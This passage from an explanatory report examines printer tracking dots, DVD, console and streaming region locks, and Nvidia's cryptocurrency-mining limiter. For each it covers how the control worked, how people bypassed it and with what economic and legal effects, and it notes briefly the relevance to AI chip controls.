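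Anzuoni tried the tool on a page from a Xerox PrimeLink C9065 and another from a smaller DocuColor machine. It found nothing on either, although he could see dots on the second page under ultraviolet light. He suspected that the publicity had prompted companies to change their codes, but also thought the tool might never have included these patterns. The second explanation doesn't require companies to have secretly changed anything. Some of the Dresden samples came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so the collection probably covered older printers best.

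ScienceBlogs reported in 2018 on a thesis by Peter Buck, a Dutch researcher, who decoded a pattern that Hewlett-Packard, Kyocera, Lexmark and Ricoh used. He also worked out that one column of the Xerox grid shows whether a page is a print or a photocopy. Most of the manufacturers that the Dresden team contacted declined to comment. One referred the team to the German central bank and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, but neither could explain anything.

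### The Reality Winner case

Many people know about tracking dots from the arrest of Reality Winner in June 2017. Winner worked for a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. She printed a top-secret report on Russian interference in the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The Intercept published a scan that still showed the yellow dots.

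The FBI gave a different account of how it found her. In an affidavit, Garrick (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*, the agent on the case, set out these steps:

1. On 30 May, the news outlet contacted the agency about its planned story and provided a copy of the report.
2. The agency saw that the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out.
3. It checked its records and found that six people had printed the report, including Winner.
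4. It searched the six people's desk computers and found e-mail contact with the outlet only on hers.
5. On 3 June, Winner admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report, removed it and posted it.

Garrick never mentioned dots. The Intercept published its story on 5 June, two days after she confessed.

The day after publication, people outside the government decoded the dots in the published scan. The dots encoded a printer's serial number and a time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017. Errata Security (2017), a security blog, pointed out that the NSA logs its print jobs and could match these details to a person. If the six people had printed their copies at different times, the dots could have identified Winner without anyone searching their computers.

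Fortune (2018) acknowledged that the FBI had not mentioned the dots but wrote that they "no doubt clinched the case" against Winner. TU Dresden stated that she had reportedly been identified and convicted because of them. EFF thought it quite possible that the dots had played no role, although evidence that they had would have helped its campaign.

Investigators may have examined the dots even though Garrick does not mention them, because he wrote that he was including only enough to justify an arrest. His account does not depend on them, however. The New York Review of Books judged that investigators would probably have caught Winner anyway, and added that a reporter had told an intelligence source that the envelope came from Georgia, where she lived. CBS News' *I am not a traitor* also reported that the NSA could see on its network that she had printed the report.

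The case is therefore poor evidence that the dots catch people. They would have mattered more in an office without print records, or if hundreds of people had printed the same report. The case may still have made the dots a stronger deterrent, because anyone who believes they exposed Winner has a reason to fear them, whether or not they did.

### Current printers and the law

Printers in use today still add dots. *Decoding Yellow Dot Patterns* (Duboiski, 2025) describes how forensic examiners compare them to see whether two pages came from the same machine. Duboiski works for Regula, which sells equipment for this purpose, so he has a reason to stress the dots' value, but he also reports that some colour laser printers add no yellow dots and others leave the time out of the pattern. He adds that manufacturers provide no official information and that examiners have no approved library of decoded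 patterns.

Collectors of Pokémon cards supplied more evidence in January 2025. Dealers had sold supposed prototypes from the 1990s, which the grading company CGC had certified as genuine. cllct's *CGC investigating possibly forged Pokémon prototype cards* put the total sales at more than $1 million. One buyer examined the cards and posted the results on a collectors' forum as *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*. The same serial number appeared on many of the cards. Cardlines, a site for card collectors, used the Xerox code from 2005 to date one of them to 29 June 2024.

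This shows that at least one printer was still adding dated marks in 2024, though the printer was not necessarily new. Anzuoni writes that Xerox has abandoned its original grid. If so, the cards may have come from an old machine.

No US law seems to require the dots. According to *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, a 2014 post on Bruce Schneier's blog, no law prevents a manufacturer from dropping them or letting customers opt out. But Anzuoni cites industry insiders as saying the US government made clear that printers without traceable marks might be hard to sell there.

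It is less clear whether countries outside the United States required the codes. Anzuoni writes that Japan was the first country to require them, but the Japanese manufacturers called their scheme voluntary. According to Snopes, a Xerox spokesman said in 2008 that in many cases the technology was "a requirement to do business internationally". He may have meant laws, conditions set by government buyers, or the same informal pressure as in the United States.

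### Why the dots outlived their exposure

Secrecy protected the dots well for their first twenty years, because customers could not object to something they had never heard of and forgers had no reason to look for yellow specks. But secrecy alone cannot explain why the dots survived the next twenty years, when anyone could read about them in the press.

One reason the dots have lasted is that they don't noticeably inconvenience users. Crean said that they cover less than a thousandth of the page. A photographer whose image-editing software blocks a picture of cash knows at once that something is wrong and may complain, but the owner of a laser printer never gets an error message about the dots. EFF had to persuade people to examine their own pages under a blue light before it could ask them to object to the dots.

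Manufacturers also had little to gain by removing the dots. A printer without them would look and work like any other, and its main selling point would be that the police could not trace its owner. Some customers would have good reasons to want that, but most people print invoices and school posters and would probably not pay extra for it. A company that dropped the dots would have risked its relations with governments for a few buyers.

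Few people want to remove tracking dots, because the printed page is no more useful without them, whereas removing copy protection gets someone a free game. This may be why an easy-to-use tool for this didn't appear until 2018, and why it came from a master's thesis in a university's privacy group.

The few people who want to avoid the dots include the counterfeiters the dots are meant to catch. A careful counterfeiter could also use a different type of printer, since, as far as EFF knows, only colour lasers and similar machines deliberately mark their pages with a serial number. This is a serious weakness, but it would do more harm to a block on banknote images than it does to a trace. A counterfeiter who gets past a block once can then reuse or share the file, but he has to avoid being traced every time he prints.

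Suppose a counterfeiter avoids leaving a readable mark on 95 percent of his print jobs. If the police recover a page from each of 20 jobs, and his mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one page is traceable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The real figures are unknown, and a counterfeiter who switches permanently to an unmarked printer makes no such mistakes. But many criminals are careless, and pages they printed before they learned about the dots remain traceable.

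Someone who masks the yellow dots also can't be sure that he has succeeded. The page looks the same as before, whereas a picture opens on the screen once a block on it is defeated. Another mark may still be on the page, and manufacturers have never published a complete list of what their printers add. After 2004, keeping part of the system hidden was enough to leave people in doubt.

Secrecy also hinders investigators. Before 2004, the dots could help catch counterfeiters but could hardly deter them, because so few people knew about them. Even now, Duboiski advises examiners to build their own databases from patterns that enthusiasts publish online. Nobody outside the system can judge how well it works. The central bankers' committee remarked on its success in a 1998 report, but there seems to be no public count of the counterfeiters the dots helped convict.

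### Privacy and the spread to other uses

The main objection to the dots is that they mark everyone's pages to find a few criminals. EFF argues that dissidents, union organisers and whistleblowers need anonymity to avoid retaliation, and that companies made matters worse by agreeing to the system in secret meetings with governments. In 2008 the European Union's commissioner for justice wrote that such tracking "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", including the right to privacy, but printers continued to add the dots.

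A defender could answer that an ordinary leaflet is safe unless someone opens an investigation, because the police have to ask the manufacturer for the owner's name. That requirement gives some protection in a country with independent courts, but much less in one where the leaflet itself is a crime. An employer doesn't need to ask, because it already knows its own printers' serial numbers and may keep a log of who used them.

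The dots can be used to trace documents other than banknotes, and the police soon used them that way. The first case to reach the public involved train tickets. By 2007, Europol, the EU's police agency, was receiving more requests to trace documents than to trace forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. Many of those documents may also have been forgeries, and tracing a forged passport is easy to defend. But the governments and companies that set up the system had justified it as a way to protect currency, and the public had no say when its purpose grew.

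The Pokémon case was a more welcome result of the same development. Because EFF had decoded the Xerox pattern, private buyers could use the printing date to expose what looked like an expensive fraud, without help from the police or the manufacturer. Police tracing a counterfeiter's printer need only its serial number. The time of printing is more useful for working out which of several people used a shared machine, such as an office printer. Some manufacturers leave the time out, so a printer can evidently help police trace counterfeiters, as originally intended, while recording less about its users.

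## Region codes on films and games

Region codes stopped people who had legally bought a film in one part of the world from watching it in another. Unlike banknote detection and tracking dots, they had nothing to do with crime. Film studios wanted the codes, but most makers of DVD players did not. Within a year of the first discs, people could buy players that ignored the codes.

### Release dates and prices

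In the 1990s, a Hollywood film usually opened in the United States weeks or months before it reached other countries. Yu (2012), in the legal study *Region Codes and the Territorial Mess*, explains that dubbing and censorship took time, the stars could not promote a film everywhere at once, and a film made for the American summer would open in the middle of the Australian winter if released worldwide at the same time.

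Studios feared that imported DVDs would take customers from foreign cinemas, since a film's American DVD might already be in the shops when the film opened in Tokyo. *Regional Lockout* (Elkins, 2015), a history of regional restrictions, reports that the American DVD of the horror film *The Blair Witch Project* came out in 1999 while European cinemas were still showing the film. The European distributor hired a firm to watch for sales of the American version.

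The studios also wanted to charge different prices in different countries. An American price is too high for many people in Mexico, but if a studio sells a disc for less there, importers can ship it north and undercut the American edition. Elkins describes a studio memo that gives this as one reason for putting Mexico and the United States in different regions.

The region map was a crude tool for pricing. Mexico and Australia were both in Region 4, so discs priced for Mexico carried the same code as discs priced for Australia. Region 2 combined Japan and most of Europe with Egypt and South Africa.

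Yu considers staggered release the only convincing justification for the codes, but it doesn't explain all of them. Studios also put codes on films that had no cinema run to protect, including *From Russia with Love*, a James Bond film from the 1960s, and films that went straight to video.

### The mark, the check and the licence

The region code on a film disc consists of eight yes-or-no positions, one for each region. Six stand for parts of the world, one is for places such as aircraft and cruise ships, and one was originally a spare. The player checks the position for its own region and plays the film only if the disc allows that region.

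The mark doesn't scramble anything, so a player without the check can play a disc from any region. Manufacturers had good reason to leave the check out, since customers would prefer a player that played every disc. Elkins writes that the studios put region codes on their wish list in 1995 and made them a condition for releasing films on DVD. At a meeting in Brussels in September 1996, manufacturers objected that the system would burden them without helping their business. Later that month they agreed in principle to six regions, though the studios had wanted eight.

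The studios could insist on region checks in DVD players because few people would buy a player that could not show Hollywood films. They also encrypted the discs with the Content Scrambling System (CSS). A player needs a key to unscramble the picture, and the DVD Copy Control Association, the Californian body that licenses CSS, gives keys only to companies that sign a contract requiring the region check.

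Each company receives a key from a set of 400, and every encrypted disc works with all 400. According to Yu, if a company broke the contract, the association could leave its key off future discs. This threat was awkward to carry out because it would also have punished everyone who already owned one of that company's players.

A manufacturer that refused to include the region check could not get the decryption keys its players needed to play most major films. Adobe, by contrast, had been free to turn down an early banknote detector.

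For computer drives, the region check was at first only in the computer's software, and the owner could set the region once. In 2000, new rules moved the check into the drive's firmware, the program built into the device, and let the owner change the region five times. An authorised dealer could reset the drive to allow more changes, up to a total of 25.

The new rules suited people who moved abroad but were less useful to someone with discs from two regions. Watching one British film on an American computer and then returning to American films used up two of the five region changes allowed. The rules also made the check harder to remove, because replacing the playback software no longer got rid of it.

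### Region-free players

The contract obliged manufacturers to include a region check, but they had little reason to make it strong. In *Region Coding*, technical notes prepared for EFF, Warren (2000) quotes a contributor who suspected that there were as many ways to carry out the check as there were players. Some manufacturers had left in a setting that changed the region, while other machines needed new parts, so a method that worked on one model might not work on another.

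Such settings existed partly because they saved money. Yu explains that manufacturers generally designed one player for the whole world and set its region at the end of production, so the finished player often still contained a way to change it. Owners found these settings and described them online.

Many customers didn't need to look for a setting because shops sold players that had already been converted, often at a higher price. Elkins cites an Australian newspaper report from October 1997 on the widespread use of region-free players, imported from Hong Kong and Southeast Asia, that could play discs from anywhere. DVD players had gone on sale in the United States only that year, so the first bypass of region codes that needed no skill arrived at almost the same time as the first public one.

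Lesser-known brands such as Apex, Cyberhome and Malata made most of the region-free players. Apex sold easily modified players for under $200 in large American electronics shops. Sony, by contrast, owned a film studio, and a region-free Sony player might have reduced the studio's profits.

A market research firm cited by Yu estimated that about 64 percent of DVD players in use in Europe could play discs from several regions. According to a 2006 technical handbook, modified or modifiable players made up more than half of sales in most countries outside the United States. Both figures include players whose owners never used them to play discs from other regions, so they overstate how many people bypassed the restriction.

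Americans had less reason to bypass region codes, since most Hollywood films came out in the United States first. When Yu presented his research there, he kept meeting people who had never heard of the codes. In much of Asia, many people watched films on Video CDs, an older kind of disc with no region code, so they didn't need a bypass.

In 2001 NASA had a British company convert portable DVD players to get around region codes on the International Space Station, whose crew came from several countries. In 2009 President Obama gave the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, 25 classic American films on DVD. According to a newspaper report, Brown tried to watch one and saw the words "wrong region" on the screen.

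The studios responded in 2000 with Region Code Enhancement (RCE). A disc with RCE checks the player's region setting and plays only if it is the right one, so it won't play on a machine set to accept every region. Yu writes that RCE stopped some American discs from playing on region-free machines. Elkins, relying on trade reports from November 2000, says that at first it did not. Both may be right, because players ignored the codes in different ways. Some unmodified older players also could not play RCE discs.

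The first film with RCE was *The Patriot*, a Mel Gibson war film. It reached foreign cinemas within about a month, whereas the international release of Gibson's *Braveheart* in 1995 had taken seven months. American discs therefore had much less time to compete with cinemas abroad, so region codes mattered less for *The Patriot* than for most films. Studios were bringing release dates closer together, partly because of illegal copying. In 2003 the video retailer Blockbuster argued that region codes helped pirates, who could sell copies abroad while customers waited for the official disc.

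### The 1999 break of the disc encryption

In 1999, programmers released DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled DVDs without a licence. Region-free players had already been on sale for two years, but they bypassed a different part of the system. They played original discs without copying them, while DeCSS let people save an unscrambled copy of the film on a computer. Someone who brought legally bought discs home from Japan needed only a region-free player to watch them.

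The break still weakened region codes, because the need to decrypt discs had made manufacturers sign the contract. A programmer who could unscramble a disc without the association's key was free to write playback software with no region check. The association could not solve this by cancelling one key, since people soon worked out others. Changing the encryption would have left millions of existing players unable to show new films.

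The companies behind Blu-ray, the high-definition disc that followed DVD, tried to avoid this problem by allowing each disc to carry its own security software. Studios could then strengthen the protection on new films without viewers having to replace their players.

Studios sued over DeCSS, and in 2001 an American appeals court upheld an order barring the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing it. The studios did not sue the sellers of region-free players. A lawyer for the DVD Copy Control Association told a reporter that no one was bringing or threatening such a case.

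### Regulators and courts

American law forbids the sale of devices designed mainly to get round technical protection on copyrighted works. It is unclear whether this covers region-free players. In 2003, Marybeth Peters, the head of the US Copyright Office, thought that people who watched foreign discs on them were probably getting round a protection measure, but she saw no sign that copyright owners had tried to stop the sale or use of such players.

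More than a hundred members of the public asked Peters to make it explicitly legal to bypass region codes, and the proposal drew more comments than any other that year. She refused, partly because she thought people didn't need that right. They could already watch foreign discs by buying a foreign player, or a computer drive that cost as little as $19.95 and let them change the region.

The studios might have lost if they had sued. In 2004, two federal appeals courts refused to apply the same law to a remote control that opened another company's garage doors and to chips for recycled printer cartridges. The court in the garage-door case required a connection between the bypass and a right that copyright protects. Copyright lets a studio control copying, and playing a disc on a region-free player does not copy it. Yu thinks these cases favour region-free players, although he calls the question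 unsettled.

In June 2001, Mario Monti, the EU's competition commissioner, said people had complained that region codes kept European prices high by shutting out American discs. The studios risked a fine of up to 10 percent of their disc revenue. The European Commission later dropped its inquiry after finding that prices in Europe and America had moved closer together. The higher European prices may have been temporary, or the many region-free players may have helped bring them down.

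Region codes met more hostility in Australia, where distributors complained in 1997 that the industry regarded Region 4 as too small, too poor and too linguistically diverse for anything but films that had already been hits. The competition regulator, the ACCC, warned shoppers about the codes in 2000 and then investigated whether the studios had made an illegal agreement. In 2003 its chairman, Allan Fels, called the system a private agreement to divide the world market and said he thought it was probably unlawful.

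The ACCC also joined a lawsuit over chips that let Sony's PlayStation play games from other regions. The chips also let the console play copied games, so region control was harder to separate from copying than it was with a region-free DVD player.

Australia's High Court ruled against Sony in 2005, as Elkins reports. Yu writes that the court ruled for Sony and that the ACCC was disappointed, but the article he cites for the ACCC's reaction dates from August 2003, so the regulator was evidently responding to a lower court's ruling. The High Court's judgment left Australians free to bypass region codes, and the group behind Blu-ray considered making Australia and New Zealand region-free.

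The best argument for the codes is that they let studios charge less in poorer countries. If a studio can't keep cheap discs sold in Mexico out of the United States, it may charge Mexicans the American price. Three economists who examined the system for Australia in 2002 accepted that charging different prices in different countries can benefit the seller, but concluded that it often leaves society worse off. Some Australians still defended the codes, arguing that higher disc prices would make Australian films more profitable to produce.

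### HD DVD, Blu-ray and games consoles

Of DVD's two possible successors, Blu-ray had three regions and HD DVD had no region codes. Studios wanted to control release dates, so New Line released *Hairspray* on Blu-ray in November 2007 but held back the HD DVD, which people could play anywhere, until early 2008.

Blu-ray won within months. Elkins takes this as a sign that region codes still mattered to the industry. The codes probably helped, but every PlayStation 3 also had a Blu-ray drive, so the victory is weak evidence of how much the codes mattered.

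| Area | DVD region | Blu-ray region |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States and Canada | 1 | A |
| Japan | 2 | A |
| Western Europe | 2 | B |
| South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong | 3 | A |
| Australia and New Zealand | 4 | B |
| Latin America | 4 | A |
| Russia and India | 5 | C |
| Mainland China | 6 | C |

On Blu-ray, the United States shares a region with Japan and Latin America, so a Mexican disc plays on an American machine. This removed the barrier that the studios had defended in their memo. Region codes were optional on both DVD and Blu-ray. Most classical music and opera DVDs had none, and on Blu-ray many studios, including major ones such as Warner Brothers, also sold films without them.

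Games consoles had region locks before DVD players did. The Nintendo Entertainment System of the 1980s was among the first devices with parts designed to keep out foreign products. A console company designs the machine and decides who may publish games for it, so it doesn't need to persuade other manufacturers to include a check. Even so, the companies gradually gave up the lock on games. Sony let publishers decide whether to lock their PlayStation 3 games, and nearly all chose not to. Microsoft announced a lock for the Xbox One in 2013 and dropped it before the console went on sale. Nintendo kept its lock through the Wii U and abandoned it with the Switch in 2017.

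In 2025, Nintendo brought back regional restrictions in a different form. The only Switch 2 sold in ordinary Japanese shops was a version limited to the Japanese language and to user accounts registered in Japan. It cost 49,980 yen, or about $334, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo will sell a cheaper $330 Switch 2 in Japan*. A version with other languages cost 69,980 yen and was available only from Nintendo's own online store. The article suggested that Nintendo probably wanted to deter resellers from buying consoles cheaply while the yen was weak and selling them abroad.

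The motive is still pricing, but the restriction now protects the price of the console. BGR's *It Might Be Cheaper To Buy A Nintendo Switch 2 In Japan* explains that an owner with a Japanese account can buy games and extra content only from the Japanese online shop. Owners of old consoles could fit a chip that changed what the machine accepted. Nintendo, however, keeps each account's country in its own records, so modifying the console would not by itself open a foreign shop.

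Nintendo explains on its support pages how to switch a Switch 2 between five regions, and warns that certain models can't be changed. A customer in Japan can pay 20,000 yen more for a version without this lock. Region-free DVD players also cost extra, but other companies collected that money.

### Location blocking on streaming services

Streaming services check a viewer's region on the server, so they don't need a mark on a disc or a check in a player. When someone requests a film, the server estimates their country from their IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection, and either sends the film or displays a notice that it isn't available there. A shop can also ask for a payment card from the right country. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, whom Yu quotes, expected these online checks to enforce regional prices more effectively than discs had. When people tried to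 visit Apple's American iTunes Store from a British computer, Apple already sent them to the British store.

A streaming service checks a customer's region on its own server, so it does not depend on a low-cost manufacturer to enforce the restriction well, and customers have no hidden setting to find. However, the server receives only an IP address, not the viewer's actual location. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a customer's traffic through another computer, possibly abroad, and the server receives that computer's address instead.

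People were getting around these blocks well before streaming replaced discs. In 2012, Yu described viewers abroad who paid third parties such as My Expat Network for television from home. Others used unauthorised streaming sites, although many would have paid the broadcaster if it had let them. A stricter block would probably have sent more viewers to those sites.

A streaming service can respond to people who get around its region limits in ways that a disc maker could not. Netflix began blocking VPN connections in 2016, and VPN companies can respond by changing their IP addresses. A VPN subscriber may lose access at any time and have to wait or try another company, while a region-free player from 1998 will still play its owner's old discs for as long as it works.

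In July 2026, the EU's highest court considered whether a block is legally effective if people can get around it with a VPN. The case was about a free Dutch-language scholarly edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts on a Belgian website. Copyright in the manuscripts has expired in Belgium but protects parts of them in the Netherlands until 2037, so the publishers blocked visitors from the Netherlands. The Anne Frank Fonds, which owns the copyright, objected that readers there could still reach the site through a VPN.

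The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the publishers on the main question, ruling that a block can count as effective if it is state of the art, even though a VPN defeats it (*Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking*, 2026). If a block falls short of that standard, the website's publisher is responsible, not the VPN company.

Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* explains the court's reasoning. The judges weighed what was technically possible, what it cost and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. They declined to require a stricter system just because it would be harder to get round, since it could also keep out readers in countries where the manuscripts are free to all. The site had also asked visitors to declare that they were in a permitted country, but the court did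 not count this as an effective measure because it relied on their honesty. The court left the Dutch courts to decide whether the site's geo-block is good enough.

The court set a legal standard and did not measure how many Dutch readers get past the block. The publishers also wanted as many readers as the law allowed, whereas a film studio may want to keep foreign viewers out even if that means turning away some lawful ones. A studio that finds the legal standard too weak can demand a stricter block in its contract with the streaming service, much as studios once required DVD player makers to include region checks.

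## Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia designed its own chips and wrote the software that ran them, so unlike the film studios, it could restrict its products without persuading other companies to cooperate. The limiter lasted about twenty months. For most of that time, miners could get around part of it, and they earned money from any speed they recovered.

### The shortage of graphics cards

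A graphics card is built around a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Games use it to draw images, but it also suits cryptocurrency mining. In 2021 there were too few cards for both gamers and miners. TechSpot (2021) blamed several causes, including mining, heavy demand from gamers, component shortages and shipping problems during the pandemic. The list price of Nvidia's RTX 3080 was about $700, but new ones sold on eBay that June for an average of $1,948.

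Nobody knows exactly how many cards miners bought. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10 percent of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought about 700,000 GPUs in three months. Tom's Hardware calculated that this would be a quarter of all discrete graphics cards sold in that period (*eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023*, 2023).

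Ethereum miners competed to guess a number that passed a mathematical test, using computers to try one number after another. The winner added the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record and received new coins. This happened about every 13 seconds (Wilson, 2022, *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*). Miners commonly joined pools, which divided the coins according to how fast each member's graphics cards could guess. Miners call a guess a hash, and an RTX 3080 made about 98 million hashes a second.

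Some cryptocurrencies use a test that specialised machines can do far faster than any graphics card. Ethereum's test instead used a lot of memory, which suited the graphics cards that ordinary people could buy. This let more people mine, but it also made miners compete with gamers for the same cards.

### How the limiter recognised mining

The same use of memory made mining easy to detect. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, explains that the speed of Ethereum mining depends on how quickly the card's memory delivers data, and that the card fetches this data almost entirely from random memory addresses. Games and other heavy calculations don't use memory this way. Smith never saw the limiter slow anything other than mining on an RTX 3060, so false positives seem to have been rare.

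Nvidia published few details of how the limiter worked, except that the driver looked for specific features of the Ethereum calculation. The company tried to address the worry that one altered driver would remove the limit from every card. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes it as saying that there was "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware (the basic software stored on the card). Presumably these parts checked one another, so that the card would not accept an altered driver. Because the limiter relied partly on the chip, its history is relevant to proposals to build controls into AI chips.

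Nvidia had other aims besides getting cards to gamers. Smith points out that miners would sell their used cards when the boom ended, and Nvidia would then have to compete with those cards. This had happened in 2018. The company also hoped that miners would move to its dedicated mining processors, which had no display outputs and were therefore useless for games.

Those processors were not very attractive. The fastest model that Nvidia announced in February 2021 made 86 million hashes a second and used 320 watts, according to AnandTech. An unrestricted RTX 3080 made 98 million and used 224 watts. Nvidia expected mining processor sales of $400 million in the quarter that ended in the summer of 2021 but sold only $266 million, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion*. Sales fell to $105 million the next quarter.

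### From the first driver to the full unlock

The RTX 3060 went on sale with the limiter on 25 February 2021. In March, Nvidia released a driver for software developers that did not contain the complete limiter. Two technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the card mined at full speed with this driver. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which lifted the limit in some configurations.

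Nvidia removed the driver from its site, but people who had downloaded it could keep it. The handshake did not block the driver, presumably because it was genuine. This was the first public bypass, less than a month after the limiter went on sale, and it took hardly any skill because owners only had to install a driver.

Nvidia revised the limiter in mid-May, when it began shipping new RTX 3060 cards whose firmware required a driver newer than the one from March. On 18 May it announced that new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have the limiter. These models had originally gone on sale without it, so the new boxes carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Cards that people already owned did not change. Nvidia left the $1,500 RTX 3090 unrestricted because it earned miners less for its price.

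The revised limiter was fully effective for less than three months. On 15 August, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised limited cards from 50 percent of their full mining speed to between 68 and 70 percent. In October, the developers of T-Rex, another mining program, released their own bypass.

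Nvidia still expected the rest of the limit to hold. At an investor conference on 6 December, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the cards could not be fully unlocked, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). She argued that the limited cards worked only with Nvidia's drivers, so large mining companies would buy the dedicated processors instead, though sales of those processors had just fallen by 60 percent.

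Early in 2022 Nvidia put a third version of the limiter into two new cards, the RTX 3050 and an RTX 3080 with more memory. Around the same time, a hacking group called Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its demands, but apparently never published one. Other people offered programs they called full unlocks, which actually installed malware.

In May 2022, five months after Kress had ruled out a full unlock, the mining software company NiceHash released a program that removed the limit from most of the affected cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080* reports that testers at the Polish site Benchmark.pl measured 117 million hashes a second on an RTX 3080 Ti, compared with 85 to 88 million before. Some RTX 3060 owners said the program had no effect.

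NiceHash's competitor Kryptex announced a similar unlock almost immediately. Soon afterwards, NiceHash recovered 90 percent of full speed on the RTX 3050 and the 12GB RTX 3080, the two cards with the third version of the limiter (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, 2022).

### What a bypass was worth

For example, a card might make 100 million hashes a second without the limiter and 50 million with it. A 70 percent unlock raises its speed from 50 million to 70 million, which increases the owner's income by 40 percent, although the card is still 30 percent slower than an unrestricted one. A full unlock doubles both the speed and the income.

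Wilson reports that an unrestricted RTX 3080 earned an estimated $11.75 a day before electricity on 2 September 2021, or almost exactly $12 a day for every 100 million hashes a second. The table applies this rate to a mining farm of 1,000 cards.

| Speed (share of full speed) | Income per card per day | Income of the farm per day | Gain from the bypass per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (limited) | $6.00 | $6,000 | – |
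| 70% | $8.40 | $8,400 | $2,400 |
| 90% | $10.80 | $10,800 | $4,800 |
| 100% | $12.00 | $12,000 | $6,000 |

The partial unlock of August 2021 would have earned this farm an extra $72,000 in 30 days. A full unlock would have earned it $180,000, had one existed then. Some farms were much larger. The mining company Hut 8 spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) estimates that this bought 20,000 to 60,000 cards.

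The payout varied a great deal. When mining was less profitable, Tom's Hardware reported that an RTX 3080 could earn a little over $5 a day after costs. Even then, installing a program that fully unlocked its cards would have been worth roughly $2,500 a day to the same farm.

A bypass also affected whether a limited card was worth buying. In August 2021, limited RTX 3080s sold for about $1,450 and unrestricted ones for $1,800 or more. At the payout above, and ignoring electricity, the unrestricted card would pay for itself in about 153 days. The limited card would take about 247 days at half speed, or 176 days with the 70 percent unlock. The payback time mattered because Ethereum's developers planned to end mining. By December 2021, they expected to do so in the first half of 2022. A miner who bought a half-speed card in September 2021 would not have earned back its price until May 2022.

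A farm that unlocked its cards gained largely at the expense of other miners. Ethereum's rules made mining harder as total computing power grew, so faster cards did not create many more coins. If other farms unlocked their cards, a farm whose cards stayed limited received a smaller share of the coins. Miners therefore had a reason to install each new bypass, even if they would all have been nearly as well off if nobody had installed it.

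Mining software companies had to compete for owners of cards with the limiter. NiceHash told these owners that they could "earn more profits than any other mining software on the market", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*.

### Did more cards reach gamers?

Kress admitted in December 2021 that Nvidia did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners. In the quarter that ended in summer 2021, more than 80 percent of the newest-generation GeForce cards it shipped had the limiter, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. TechSpot took this as a sign that most of them had ended up with gamers, but miners could also buy cards with the limiter.

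Many miners bought cards with the limiter anyway. In interviews with PCMag, summarised by Notebookcheck, miners said that the shortage had left them little choice, and that a fast card with the limiter could still earn more than a cheaper one without it. Mein-MMO's *Nvidia's crypto lock should secure new graphics cards for gamers* reports an interview with a miner who had about 95 cards, said he earned around $4,500 a month and called the limiter "pointless". He and his colleagues still preferred unrestricted cards when they could get them, which could make limited cards cheaper for everyone else.

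The best evidence that the limiter made cards cheaper for gamers comes from eBay in August 2021. TechSpot found that most limited RTX 3060 Ti cards sold for around $850, while unrestricted ones cost at least $1,250, though the two performed identically in games. Changes in the price of Ethereum can't explain the difference, because TechSpot compared both versions in the same month. A gamer could therefore save about $400 by choosing the limited card. But miners may have bid up the price of the remaining unrestricted cards, in which case Nvidia's policy lowered the price of limited cards by less than $400.

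The August bypass also weakened this protection. An unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti made about 60 million hashes a second, so at $1,250 it cost about $21 per million hashes a second. The limited card cost about $28 per million at half speed, which made it a poor buy, but only about $20 with the 70 percent unlock.

Wilson's model assumes that miners set the price of the cards that offer the most mining speed for the money. If he is right, miners were probably still competing with gamers for RTX 3060 Ti cards with the limiter after the unlock. The limiter was more effective on the RTX 3080, where by the same calculation the limited card cost about $21 per million hashes per second and the unrestricted one $18.

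AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, did not limit mining on its cards, so its prices are another comparison. The German site 3DCenter tracked shop prices in Germany and Austria. In May 2021, Nvidia's newest cards cost an average of 318 percent of their list price and AMD's cost 216 percent, according to Notebookcheck's *GeForce RTX 30 and Radeon RX 6000 average prices fall*. By that summer, Nvidia's average had fallen to 150 percent and AMD's to 153 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA & AMD GPU Prices Up 7% Since August in Germany* (2021).

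Nvidia's cards had lost their extra markup over AMD's just as the versions with the limiter arrived, and it did not return when prices rose again. At the end of October, Digital Trends' *Graphics cards are still more than double their list price, report finds* (2021) put Nvidia's cards at 95 percent above list price and AMD's at 90 percent above. This pattern would make sense if the limiter had made Nvidia's cards less attractive to miners.

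But other events that summer may also have lowered prices. China cracked down on mining, and igor'sLAB reported that the price of an RTX 3060 there fell from well over $1,000 in May to about $700. Nvidia was also planning to make more RTX 3060s. Mining had become less profitable since May, and the prices that had risen most may have fallen most simply because they had been so high.

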